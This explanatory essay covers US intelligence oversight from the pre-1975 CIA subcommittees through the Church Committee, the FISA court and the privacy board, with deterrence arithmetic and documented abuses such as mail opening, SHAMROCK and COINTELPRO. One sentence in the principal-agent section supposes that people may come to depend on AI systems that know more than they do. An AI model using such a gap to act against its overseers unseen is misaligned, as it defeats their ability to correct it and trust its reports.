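# How well intelligence oversight bodies have worked, from the Church Committee to the FISA court

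## What intelligence oversight is and who does it in the United States

Intelligence oversight means checking whether a country's secret agencies obey the law. The institutions that do this are either outside an agency's chain of command or independent within it. In the United States, they are mainly two committees of Congress, a court that sits in secret, inspectors general inside the agencies, and a small privacy board. All took their present form in 1976 or later, after newspapers and then a Senate investigation disclosed that the agencies had spied on Americans for years.

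People who do intelligence oversight disagree about its purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a 2018 briefing for members of Congress, describes several views. Some members think the committees exist to make the agencies better at their job. Others see them as a counterweight to the president, who might bend intelligence to suit a policy. Still others want a check on the agencies themselves, which they suspect of acting illegally or of resisting elected leaders. A committee that wins an agency more money and better management has succeeded by the first standard, but it may not have checked either the president or the agency.

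### What the agencies do, and what secrecy takes away

The Congressional Research Service counted seventeen intelligence organisations in 2018, but most of the history of oversight concerns three of them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad, analyses what they report, and runs secret operations in other countries. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a police force and a domestic intelligence service, so it watches suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States and can arrest them.

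A government can use any of these powers against its own citizens, and the US government has done so. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* lists practices including the CIA's opening of mail, the copying of telegrams for the NSA, and the FBI's infiltration of civil rights and anti-war groups.

People are less likely to notice when an intelligence agency wrongs them than when another arm of government does. Someone whose door the police break down can hire a lawyer, complain to a newspaper or sue, while someone whose telegrams the NSA is copying does not know there is anything to complain about. Criminal wiretaps tend to come out because a prosecutor who wants to use the recording has to produce it, but most intelligence surveillance never leads to a trial. Suing on suspicion does not help much either, because a federal court will hear only a plaintiff who can show an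 injury, and the proof is in the agency's files. Even members of Congress could be watched without knowing it. According to the Levin Center, the NSA's watch list included Senator Frank Church, two other senators who served on the committee he led, and the congressman who ran the parallel investigation in the House.

Classification prevents journalists and voters from seeing most of what the agencies do. Executive branch officials mark information as confidential, secret or top secret according to the harm they think its release would do, and people need both a security clearance and a need to know to see it. An overseer who finds something wrong in a classified file generally cannot tell the public unless the executive branch, which is under review, agrees. Congress also gave up some of its ordinary tools in 1949, when it passed a law exempting the CIA from disclosing its personnel, budget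 and operations.

Intelligence oversight substitutes for direct public scrutiny. A few people have access to the secret material on the public's behalf, and the public has to trust them to examine it.

### Supervision before 1975

For nearly thirty years after Congress created the CIA in 1947, hardly anyone oversaw it. Congress had committed its committees in 1946 to "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their charge. But the Senate left the CIA to two temporary subcommittees with no real authority over it, one from the Armed Services Committee and one from Appropriations, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). They met rarely and behind closed doors, typically with only the chairman and the CIA director present, and kept no records. The House had much the same arrangement. In the early years, none of the subcommittees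 had anywhere to store secret papers, so members gave their documents, and even their own notes, back to the CIA for safekeeping.

Early congressional oversight of the CIA was weak partly because the agency resisted it and partly because Congress showed little interest. Allen Dulles, the director for most of the 1950s, worked with President Eisenhower to block any stronger committee, and Congress's audit office gave up trying to audit the agency in 1962 because the CIA would not give it meaningful access. Yet Dulles also kept asking the existing subcommittees to meet more often, if only because he feared what might replace them, and he got little response. The Senate Appropriations subcommittee met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. Leverett Saltonstall, a Republican who had chaired Armed Services, told the Senate that the CIA was not reluctant to answer questions, but that members were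 reluctant to ask them because they might learn things they would rather not know.

In 1953, his first year in the Senate, Mike Mansfield, a Democrat from Montana, proposed a joint congressional committee to oversee the CIA. He proposed it again in 1954, and Saltonstall let both bills die. In 1955 Mansfield tried once more, with 35 co-sponsors from both parties. Eisenhower publicly opposed the bill, and the senior chairmen united against it. Saltonstall said he knew as much about the CIA as was wise. The Senate rejected the bill in April 1956 by 59 to 27, with ten of its co-sponsors voting against it.

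The old system did provide some oversight. In 1965 CIA officers met the four subcommittees 34 times. Two House subcommittees heard in advance about the Bay of Pigs operation of 1961, a failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained Cuban exiles, and one subcommittee heard the plans in some detail. There is no record that their members objected. But the subcommittees' attention varied with the interests of a few elderly chairmen. In 1971, the year a senator publicly acknowledged that the CIA had been running a secret war in Laos, the Senate Armed Services subcommittee did not meet at all.

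The strongest evidence against the arrangement comes from 1973. The CIA's inspector general had compiled 693 pages on past activities that might cause a scandal, including mail opening, surveillance of Americans and drug experiments on people without their knowledge. William Colby, who was about to become director, privately described the file to four senior members of the two Armed Services committees and assured them that the activities had stopped. Three accepted his assurance. The fourth, Representative Lucien Nedzi, asked for the file and read it, but took no further action in the subcommittee he chaired.

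In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported a large CIA operation against anti-war activists and other dissidents inside the United States. Much of what it printed was in the file that Colby had described to the four members the year before, but now the public knew about it too. Five weeks after the report, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate and gave the job to a special committee under Frank Church. Church said of the earlier arrangement that "the watchdog committee never really watched the dog," according to the Levin Center.

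Even then the old chairmen resisted. Barry Goldwater, who sat on Church's committee, wrote to a colleague that the less Congress knew about the CIA, the better off the country was. In the spring of 1976 the Senate Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 to replace the plan for a permanent oversight committee with another temporary study. The Senate Historical Office credits Mansfield, by then majority leader, with putting together the compromise that saved the plan.

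### The bodies that replaced it

The first piece of the new system was the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which at the end of 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on covert action unless the president first made a finding and reported it to Congress. A finding is an authorisation, now always written, that the operation is important to national security. Unlike spying, which gathers information, covert action is intended to influence events abroad while keeping the government's role hidden, for example by funding a political party or arming a rebel group.

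The Senate created the Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 May 1976. The committee had sole authority in the Senate over legislation and budgets for the CIA, but under a bargain with the chairmen of other committees, it had to share responsibility for military intelligence with the Armed Services Committee and for the FBI with the Judiciary Committee. Members could serve only eight years. Abraham Ribicoff, one of the senators who shaped the plan, wanted the limit so that members would not become apologists for the agencies. The Senate abolished the limit in 2004 on the advice of the 9/11 Commission, which thought members needed more time to learn the subject.

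The House created its own Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1977. A law passed in 1980 requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities and any illegal ones. The committees still mostly review what an agency has already done. They may hear of an operation beforehand, but they have no vote on whether it goes ahead. Several other committees still share responsibility for overseeing intelligence, and the same commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional".

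The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 introduced prior approval, which means that an agency must get permission before it acts. The act regulates surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States, and it created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) to hear the government's requests in secret. Much of this law depends on whether the target is a "US person". The term covers citizens and lawful permanent residents wherever they are, most American companies, and associations made up largely of such people. Foreigners abroad have far weaker protection. Since 2008 a provision called Section 702 has allowed the government to collect their communications with the help of American companies without a court order for each target. The court approves the rules for the whole programme once a year. The programme also incidentally collects messages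 that Americans send to those foreigners.

That provision expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Congress is debating whether to renew it and whether to require a warrant. A court ruling on the programme remains secret, and in late November a privacy organisation was reported to have sued for its release (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

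Inspectors general audit and investigate an agency from inside and report to both its head and Congress. The CIA had long had an inspector general, but he depended on the director. Congress made the post independent in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. The president now appoints the CIA's inspector general, and the Senate confirms the choice.

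The newest body is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes. Congress set it up inside the White House in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. Its five members cannot all come from one party. PCLOB's *History and Mission* describes wide access to executive branch records, including classified ones. The board can review and advise, but it cannot give agencies orders. For part of 2025 it also lacked the power to open or close projects, The Record reported, because President Trump had removed Democratic members that January and left a single Republican. Litigation over the removals was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026) argued for the board's side in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

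### Four questions to ask of any overseer

Oversight can fail in several ways, and the years before 1975 include examples of most of them. For each case, it helps to ask whether the overseer knew about the conduct, understood it, could stop it, and did stop it.

Most senators in the 1950s and 1960s had no idea what the CIA was doing. Knowing that a programme exists is also different from understanding it. A chairman who hears one described over breakfast, with no staff or documents, may not grasp how many people it affects or what law it breaks. Three of the four members whom Colby briefed in 1973 chose to be in roughly that position.

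Oversight bodies differ in how much power they have. The FISA court can refuse a request. A congressional committee can press for a law or a budget cut, but this takes months and needs votes from members of Congress who have not seen the secret material. The privacy board can publish a critical report but cannot force anyone to act on it.

The last question is whether overseers have the will to act, and Nedzi's case shows why it needs to be asked separately. He chaired a subcommittee and had read the file, but he let the matter rest. He was not simply negligent. Colby had told him that the activities were over, and he complained in 1973 that the scope of real congressional oversight was still "unformed and uncertain". A duty to report to Congress would have changed nothing here, because it does little for an overseer who already has the facts but no settled idea of what to do with them.

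A "no" to the fourth question does not always count against the overseers. The House members who heard about the Bay of Pigs seem to have thought it a reasonable plan. They were wrong, but overseers who examine an operation and decide to let it run have done their job, unlike those who never asked. This excuse is much weaker where the conduct was illegal.

### Why success is hard to count

Counts of reported violations, refused requests and opened investigations are hard to use as measures of how well oversight works. Good oversight deters violations, which lowers the number reported, but it also catches more of those that happen, which raises it.

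Overseers can report more violations even as an agency breaks its rules less often. Suppose an agency breaks its rules 1,000 times a year and its overseers catch one case in ten, so they report 100 violations. If the overseers improve, the agency might grow more careful and break the rules only 400 times, but the overseers might catch half of those and report 200. These numbers are invented because nobody can observe the true figure for a secret agency. The published count leaves out violations that nobody detected, and it doesn't show how many the agency decided not to risk.

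Approval rates have the same defect. A court that grants nearly every request may be approving them without real scrutiny, or the agency's lawyers may have learned to send it only requests that will pass. Distinguishing between the two requires evidence beyond the rate, about what happened to the requests before the judge ruled.

The better evidence comes from cases where an outside event, such as a leak or a later investigation, revealed what an overseer had missed, so that one can compare what the agency was doing with what the overseer knew at the time. The Church Committee's work allows this comparison for the old subcommittees. But such cases are skewed toward failures, because scandals get press coverage. When an official drops a bad idea because the committee would hate it, the only record may be a classified memo.

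The congressional chairmen who supervised the intelligence agencies before 1975 kept so few records that, when critics attacked them that year, they could not show what they had done. Some of their supervision may have been better than it looks, but there is now no good way to tell.

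## Why a secret agency is hard to oversee

Congress creates an agency to do work that Congress cannot do itself, and the agency's staff then know far more about that work than any member does. Many of the chairmen who supervised the CIA before 1975 were incurious, but keener members would have faced much the same difficulty. Economists call it a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent that knows more about it. The gap in knowledge does little harm if the two want the same thing, but if they don't, the agent can do as it likes and the principal may never find out. Patients are in this position with surgeons and shareholders with managers, and people may come to be in it with AI systems more capable than they are.

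McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) described two ways that elected officials control the bureaucracy. One is oversight, by which they meant monitoring what officials do and rewarding or punishing them for it. The other is procedure, meaning rules about how an agency must reach its decisions. An environmental regulator, for example, generally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments, so the companies and campaigners it affects can object before the rule is final. An intelligence agency can't invite public comments on a plan to tap someone's telephone. Its results are also hard to judge, because a year without a terrorist attack may mean that the agency did well or that nobody was planning one.

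Scholars disagree about how bad this is. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) describe one school that expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Another school points to how much oversight legislators do and assumes it is enough. Much depends on whether legislators can learn about an agency from anyone except the agency.

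### Patrols and alarms

In the early 1980s many political scientists thought that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that these critics were looking for only one form of it, the "police patrol", in which Congress searches for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list its typical activities as reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. This work is expensive, and much of it turns up nothing.

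The alternative is "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency themselves, then waits for them to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer this method because other people do the watching at their own expense, the complaints concern things voters care about, and a member who resolves a complaint gets the credit. Congress may therefore be overseeing an agency quite well even if it rarely inspects it.

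This is a fair defence for most agencies, but secrecy keeps people from raising the alarm. As with the copied telegrams, the people harmed seldom know there is anything to report, and a legislator who can't discuss their case in public gains little credit for taking it up. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, noted that investigative journalists and watchdog groups often spur other committees into action. The intelligence committees mostly lack this help, and they can't use public disclosure, which the commission considered democracy's best means of oversight.

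Warnings of abuse at a secret agency come mostly from inside it, from employees who complain to a superior or an inspector general, or leak to the press. Congress could make up for the lack of outside warnings by checking on the agency more routinely, which is roughly what the intelligence committees are for. But an essay in E-International Relations finds that intelligence oversight has been overwhelmingly reactive. It counts four major crises, or "fires", that overseers responded to, beginning with the CIA's illegal activity at home in the mid-1970s, and describes their attention fading after each one. A committee that mostly reacts will hear mainly about abuses serious enough for someone to risk a career, or prison, by disclosing them.

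### When it pays to obey

Overseers do not have to catch every violation. In the economics of crime, an agency that weighs costs and benefits will obey a rule when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose the agency gains 10 by breaking a rule and faces a penalty of 100 if caught. It does better to comply only if the chance of being caught exceeds 10 percent. At 5 percent, for example, the expected penalty is only 5, so the agency still gains by breaking the rule.

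A weak penalty makes deterrence much harder. If the penalty is 20, overseers have to detect more than half of all violations to deter them. If it is 8, perhaps because the worst consequence is an awkward closed hearing, even certain detection will not deter anyone. Overseers also have to act on what they find. With the original penalty of 100, suppose they detect 30 percent of violations but pursue only a quarter of those. The real chance of punishment is then 7.5 percent, too low to deter the violation. Representative Nedzi, for example, read the CIA's file of past abuses in 1973 and let the matter rest.

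The condition is a simplification. Officers who believe they are preventing an attack may put a very high value on breaking the rule. An officer may also gain from a violation that the director later has to answer for. People in the agency respond to the chance of detection they believe they face, so a better method of inspection deters nobody until they hear of it. Some violations involve no calculation. An analyst who misunderstands a rule needs training, or software that blocks the mistake, more than a bigger penalty.

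### Several overseers with one source

Since 1975 the United States has added overseers, which should raise the chance of detecting violations, but whether it does depends on where the overseers get their information. Suppose three overseers work independently and each catches 40 percent of violations. Each misses 60 percent, so the share that all three miss is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent, and together they catch 78.4 percent.

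Now suppose that all three overseers rely on the same agency briefing, which covers 40 percent of the violations. They all miss the same 60 percent, and adding more overseers who rely on that briefing would not change this. The table applies the deterrence condition to these cases, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 20.

| Arrangement | Violations missed | Expected penalty | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
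| One overseer | 60% | 8 | No |
| Three overseers, one shared briefing | 60% | 8 | No |
| Two on the briefing, one with its own source | 36% | 12.8 | Yes |
| Three overseers with separate sources | 21.6% | 15.7 | Yes |

Giving one overseer its own source of information helps more here than adding any number of people to the briefing. The bottom row is probably too optimistic for a real agency, because a violation that officials have hidden well from one overseer is likely to escape the others too.

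More overseers may also mean less effort from each. If each of three overseers assumes the others are looking and catches only 15 percent of problems, together they miss 61.4 percent, slightly more than a single diligent overseer would. The overseers may also want different things. The political scientist Tobias Gibson applies principal-agent theory to the intelligence agencies, which answer to principals in all three branches of government, and concludes that the agencies end up dictating policy outcomes to their overseers.

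### Why legislators put so little into it

Regularly monitoring an intelligence agency takes time, staff and political capital. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) that members of Congress devote little of these to intelligence because they have little to gain from it. She interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

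She also counted the hearings that fifteen committees held in five of the years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in every year but one. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed, while Foreign Affairs held 104. She also found that the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year and the Commerce Committee 241, but this comparison is less telling because Commerce deals with a large part of the economy and Intelligence does much of its legislating in one annual bill.

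Members of Congress win few votes by overseeing intelligence. Foreign policy came last among voters' concerns in the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, and only about 4 percent of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory dealt with it. Intelligence is a small and mostly secret part of foreign policy. Iowa's senators learn about farming whatever their party, because farmers there will reward them for it, but no state has a comparable concentration of people who care about intelligence. Members also can't tell constituents much about their committee work. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, told Zegart that serving on the committee never got anyone a road or a bridge, and called it an act of patriotism.

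Legislators also take a long time to develop expertise in intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while a third or more of the members of the armed services committees typically have military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

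Term limits forced many members to leave the intelligence committees by the time they had learned the subject. The Senate ended its limit in 2004, but the House still had a limit of four two-year terms when Zegart wrote. Between 1975 and 2008, 15 percent of Senate Intelligence Committee members served for ten years or more, compared with 30 percent of Senate Armed Services members. In the House, the figures were 5 and 32 percent.

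Zegart doubts that Congress set term limits on the intelligence committees to keep members from becoming apologists for the agencies, because it never applied that reasoning to the armed services committees. She thinks members like the limits because they can soon move to a committee that does more for their districts. But she may underrate the risk that members become apologists. Members who oversee intelligence hear mostly from the agencies, while those who oversee the armed forces also hear from reporters, contractors and soldiers' families. Long service on an intelligence committee could make members more dependent on the agencies as well as more expert.

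Professional staff could have filled some of the gap, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's full-time staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's grew by 59 percent. For more than forty years, the agencies and the Justice Department also kept Congress's auditors out of the CIA.

The intelligence committees' other great weakness is that they can authorise programmes but not fund them. The appropriations committees provide the money separately, mostly through their defence subcommittees. In the 2010 financial year, the Senate's defence subcommittee had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion. Kit Bond, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the subcommittee usually got through the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

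An agency that dislikes a decision by the intelligence committee can therefore go to the appropriators. Lee Hamilton, who once chaired the House committee, testified that he was "frequently, continually bypassed" in this way. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller disclosed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end a satellite programme he considered wasteful and dangerous, but the appropriators had overruled it. In most other fields a committee chairman could fight such a decision openly on the floor, where every member could see the figures. Few members know the figures for intelligence, so officials can ignore the authorising committee with little risk. This makes the deterrence condition harder to meet, because the appropriators can waive the penalties the committee threatens.

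Zegart does not think more candour from the agencies would fix oversight. Even if they briefed Congress fully and immediately on everything, she argues, members without expertise would ask poor questions, and members without budget power could do little with the answers. Laws that require agencies to notify Congress address its ignorance, which she sees as only part of the problem.

### The 9/11 Commission on Congress

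The 9/11 Commission reached a similar conclusion, though it was investigating why the government had failed to prevent the attacks. It therefore judged Congress mainly on whether it had helped the agencies foresee the threat, and much less on whether it had kept them within the law.

By that standard, Congress had done badly. Between January 1998 and September 2001, the Senate Intelligence Committee held eight hearings on terrorism in addition to its annual threat review, and the House committee held perhaps two. At least fourteen House committees had some responsibility for terrorism. Members and their staff worked on small budget items or on scandals that would attract the press, and neglected what the commission called the "unglamorous but essential work of oversight".

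In *Unity of Effort in the Congress*, a section of its final report, the 9/11 Commission found that the intelligence committees "lack the power, influence, and sustained capability" for the job. It proposed either a single joint committee of both chambers or a committee in each chamber that would both authorise programmes and fund them. It wanted perhaps seven or nine members from each house, so that each member would feel personally responsible, and no limit on how long they could serve. A separate subcommittee would handle only oversight, not budgets. The commission expected resistance because members value their committee powers almost as much as their district boundaries.

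Appropriators resisted giving the intelligence committees power over funding. Only one proposal to do so had reached a vote by the time Zegart wrote, and the Senate rejected it by 73 to 24. Every member of the Senate Appropriations Committee voted against it except one, who also sat on the Intelligence Committee. In 2007 the House created a panel of appropriators and intelligence committee members to advise on the budget, but disbanded it four years later. The Senate agreed in 2004 to set up an intelligence subcommittee within Appropriations, but has still not done so, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). The House committee wants a closer link between authorising and funding, but it is not neutral, since the change would give it more power.

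### Influence that leaves no record

Counts of hearings and votes miss pressure that a committee applies in private, as Zegart concedes. The political scientist Joel Aberbach, whose work the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* draws on, studied how Congress oversees agencies and found that the most common method was for staff to talk to agency personnel. If a staff director calls the CIA to warn that the committee will hate a plan, scholars have no hearing or vote to count.

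She also concedes that agencies may drop a plan because they expect trouble. Some intelligence officials speak of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning the prospect of a congressional hearing. The same anticipation, rather than deference by Congress, may explain why Congress approved about 98 percent of what the administration requested for intelligence in the late 1990s. The 9/11 Commission noted that the White House read the political signals from Congress on spending.

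Debates in the *Congressional Record* offer one indirect test of the idea. *Tip Toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, a study of secret American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, used them to measure how much attention Congress paid to covert action. It found that attention made such operations politically riskier and more damaging, and significantly restrained presidents whatever the formal rules were. This is good evidence that presidents anticipate objections, but weaker evidence that the committees' private work restrains them, because the debates were public and the attention came mostly from fights over abuses of executive power.

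Research on other parts of government does not settle whether oversight works. *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that oversight significantly affects agencies even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* describes the broader debate about whether legislatures control bureaucracies as unresolved after decades of research.

Anticipating oversight restrains officials only if they think that the overseers will find out and can impose consequences. They have some reason to think so when the law requires them to report an operation to Congress, but much less when they are confident that the committees will never hear of it. The agencies' practice of going around the intelligence committees to the appropriators suggests that they did not much fear the intelligence committees, at least over budgets. But an agency might disregard a committee's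 opinion of a satellite and still worry about being caught opening Americans' mail.

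## The Church Committee and later investigations after the fact

For about twenty years, CIA officers opened Americans' letters to and from communist countries, knowing that this was a crime. In April 1965, a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long of Missouri was examining how federal agencies monitored the mail. The CIA worried about being caught and considered suspending its New York operation until the inquiry ended, but carried on after hearing that the chief postal inspector expected the inquiry to cool off soon, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

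Fear of exposure made the CIA more secretive about opening mail, but not more law-abiding. In 1962 its director of security approved a plan to deny everything if the operation became public and, if that failed, to find a scapegoat. An agency that fears a penalty may find it easier to hide a violation than to obey the rule. The CIA stopped opening mail only in 1973, after the Watergate scandal had raised the risk of exposure.

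An investigation after the fact can change this calculation, because it may uncover what an agency hid years earlier. Investigators need a mandate, access to documents, staff who can understand them, and a way to publish their findings. Congress has run several such inquiries, including the Church Committee, its House counterpart under Otis Pike, and a Senate study of how the CIA interrogated terrorism suspects. These three differed sharply in who controlled the documents and who controlled publication.

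### How the Church Committee got its evidence

The Senate gave the eleven-member Church Committee fifteen subjects to investigate, subpoena power, and the authority to release information by majority vote, even if the executive branch had classified it. The inquiry lasted about sixteen months and produced fourteen reports. The Levin Center counts 150 staff and 800 interviews, while the committee's own *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976) reports a staff of 100, more than 800 interviews, over 250 closed hearings and 110,000 pages of documents.

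The committee studied a limited number of programmes in depth instead of skimming hundreds. It started with Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, partly so that neither party could dismiss the inquiry as an attack on its own presidents.

The Church Committee's weak point was that, despite its subpoenas, it could never search an agency's files on its own and each agency chose which documents to hand over. The committee said it had eventually obtained every class of document except President Nixon's files, which a court order kept from it. But the agencies refused to provide particular papers, including their agreements with informers and foreign intelligence services. The committee warned of the danger in accepting the word of agencies that had abused their authority before.

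The Church Committee began its inquiry into the NSA with little information about the agency. L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old staff lawyer, was one of two people assigned to investigate it. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999) writes that he asked the Congressional Research Service for everything on the public record about the NSA and received one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The Senate committees that funded the agency had budget figures but nothing on oversight. Retired employees complained to him about unfair parking assignments. The NSA's own briefings explained its mission well but gave the two investigators no idea where to look for abuses.

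The breakthrough came in May 1975 from the CIA's 1973 file of past abuses, the one Representative Nedzi had read. It mentioned in passing that the CIA had provided the NSA with an office in New York for copying telegrams. Snider asked the NSA about this and waited weeks for an answer. When the committee put the question in writing, the NSA offered to brief only Church and the senior Republican, John Tower, and the staff could not get the two senators together. The NSA briefed Snider at the end of August, after part of the story had leaked to the press.

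In September Snider visited Louis Tordella, the NSA's recently retired deputy director, at home, where Tordella explained the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK. Three telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since the Second World War. Tordella said he sometimes heard nothing about the programme for years.

Tordella insisted that the companies had acted out of patriotism, and the companies said they could find no records of the arrangement. But in March 1976, months after the committee had finished investigating SHAMROCK, a Defense Department lawyer called Snider to say that someone at the NSA had found a file. Nine more documents turned up in April. According to these papers, the companies had worried from the start that they were breaking the law and asked for assurances from the attorney general. In 1947 they sought a promise that the government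 would not prosecute them, and the defence secretary gave it. The next year he quietly tried, without success, to have Congress change the law.

Snider found the timing highly suspicious, but the committee was about to close and he could not investigate. He got the new evidence into the final report. If the papers had arrived two months later, the official account would have left out how much the companies and the government had known about the legal risk.

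### The vote to publish

President Ford's administration let the NSA's director testify in public about the agency's surveillance of named Americans, but refused to let anyone testify about SHAMROCK. Church got a bare quorum of the committee to agree to disclose it anyway. Republican members who had missed the meeting objected, and Ford telephoned senators to ask them to reconsider. Attorney General Edward Levi then appealed to the committee in person.

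The senators were not convinced that naming the companies would harm national security. The programme had ended that May, and they did not think embarrassment or a lawsuit justified classification. A White House paper from that October supports their view, since it gives protecting the companies as the principal reason for keeping SHAMROCK secret (Ford Library, 1975). The committee voted to publish, largely along party lines, and Church read the report into the public record on 6 November 1975. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had voted to publish something despite a president's claim that it was classified.

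The committee was more accommodating about its final report. Agencies reviewed each chapter for security and accuracy, and the committee removed three entire chapters at their request, on cover, espionage and budgetary oversight. Senators could still read the full text in a classified version. According to the National Security Archive, the committee had also accepted most of the restrictions the CIA wanted on how investigators handled secret papers. This cooperation kept some information from the public, but the committee had less reason to fear a last-minute fight because the agencies had already seen the text.

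### What the committee counted

The table gives the main figures from the committee's reports. CHAOS was a CIA operation that collected information on American dissidents. MINARET was the NSA's codename for its lists of Americans whose international messages it wanted to read. Robarge (2024) explains in *US Intelligence, Domestic Surveillance, and the Time of Troubles* that the CIA ran its mail programmes in four cities to learn about Soviet and Chinese spying.

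| Activity | Agency and period | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mail opening | CIA, 1953–73 | Nearly 250,000 letters, and an index of almost 1.5 million names |
| Mail opening | FBI, 1940–66 | At least 130,000 letters in eight cities |
| SHAMROCK | NSA and its predecessors, 1945–75 | Millions of telegrams; analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month in later years |
| MINARET and related watch lists | NSA, 1969–73 | About 2,000 reports sent to other agencies |
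| CHAOS | CIA, 1967–73 | 300,000 people indexed; files on about 7,200 Americans |
| Domestic intelligence files | FBI headquarters | Over 500,000, of which 65,000 opened in 1972 alone |
| Emergency detention list | FBI | At least 26,000 people at one point |
| Files on civilians | Army, mid-1960s to 1971 | An estimated 100,000 people |

These figures do not show how many people were harmed. A single FBI file usually covered more than one person or group, while someone who wrote often to Moscow might account for dozens of opened letters. The figures also depend on which records the agencies kept. Under a procedure labelled "Do not file", FBI officials held the paperwork for break-ins and some other doubtful operations in special safes until the next annual inspection, then destroyed it.

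Counts leave out some of the worst conduct. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, in which agents tried to disrupt political groups and "neutralize" individuals. They wrote anonymous letters to employers to get people fired and to spouses to break up marriages. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as government informants, which exposed them to attack. In one letter, they told the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate.

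The FBI also campaigned for more than four years to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. as a leader. It mailed him a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, along with a note that he and his advisers took as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself.

### How limited programmes grew

One of the committee's main findings was that programmes with limited aims tended to expand. The NSA's watch lists are a well-documented example. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) traces them to the early 1960s, when other agencies occasionally asked the NSA to look out for messages about travel to Cuba or threats to the president. In 1967 the Defense Department asked for help with protests, and the NSA began watching for Americans in the anti-war and civil rights movements to see whether foreigners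 were behind the protests. Two years later its written rules no longer required any foreign link and covered people whose activities "may result in civil disturbances".

The committee found no evidence in all this of significant foreign support for the protesters. The narcotics bureau had submitted another 450 American names. The bureau was initially concerned with drug deals being arranged from public telephones in New York. It decided it could not legally tap those telephones, so it asked the NSA to monitor international lines instead, which gave the NSA access to calls from cities all over the country.

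This growth occurred partly because the FBI could keep an investigation open even when it found no evidence of communist sympathies. In its first year of investigating the NAACP, the country's best-known civil rights organisation, the FBI received a report that the group tended to avoid communist activities. Nothing it found later rebutted this, but it kept investigating for more than twenty-five years. When its New York office concluded that one of King's advisers was not a communist sympathiser, headquarters ordered the investigation to continue because there was no substantial evidence that he was *anti*-communist, a standard few people could have met.

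Another reason was that officials found uses for whatever the agencies collected. Every president from Roosevelt to Nixon received political intelligence. Lyndon Johnson, for example, asked the FBI to run checks on his critics and his opponent's staff. Tom Charles Huston, a Nixon aide who had drafted a 1970 plan to expand illegal domestic surveillance, told the committee the risk was that surveillance would move from "the kid with a bomb" to a kid with a picket sign, and then to one with the wrong bumper sticker.

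The committee picked cases that it thought reflected general problems, so its findings do not prove that secret programmes always grow. Some of its evidence shows agencies curbing their own activities. The FBI stopped its own mail opening in 1966, although it went on accepting the results of the CIA's. The CIA stopped monitoring telephone calls to Latin America after its general counsel called this illegal. In 1973 a new NSA director, Lew Allen, suspended reports from the watch lists before the Justice Department told him they were of doubtful legality. In several of these cases, a lawyer or a newcomer had asked whether the activity was legal, whereas the man who ran FBI intelligence for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone there ask.

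### What the agencies hid from their superiors

Agencies concealed their activities from Congress and from the officials who were supposed to be in charge of them. Nobody told the CIA's general counsel about the mail opening in New York while it was running, and two CIA directors apparently never knew of it. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a report to President Nixon that proposed opening mail. They admitted in it that this was illegal, but falsely told him that existing programmes had stopped. Nixon approved the proposal and withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters throughout.

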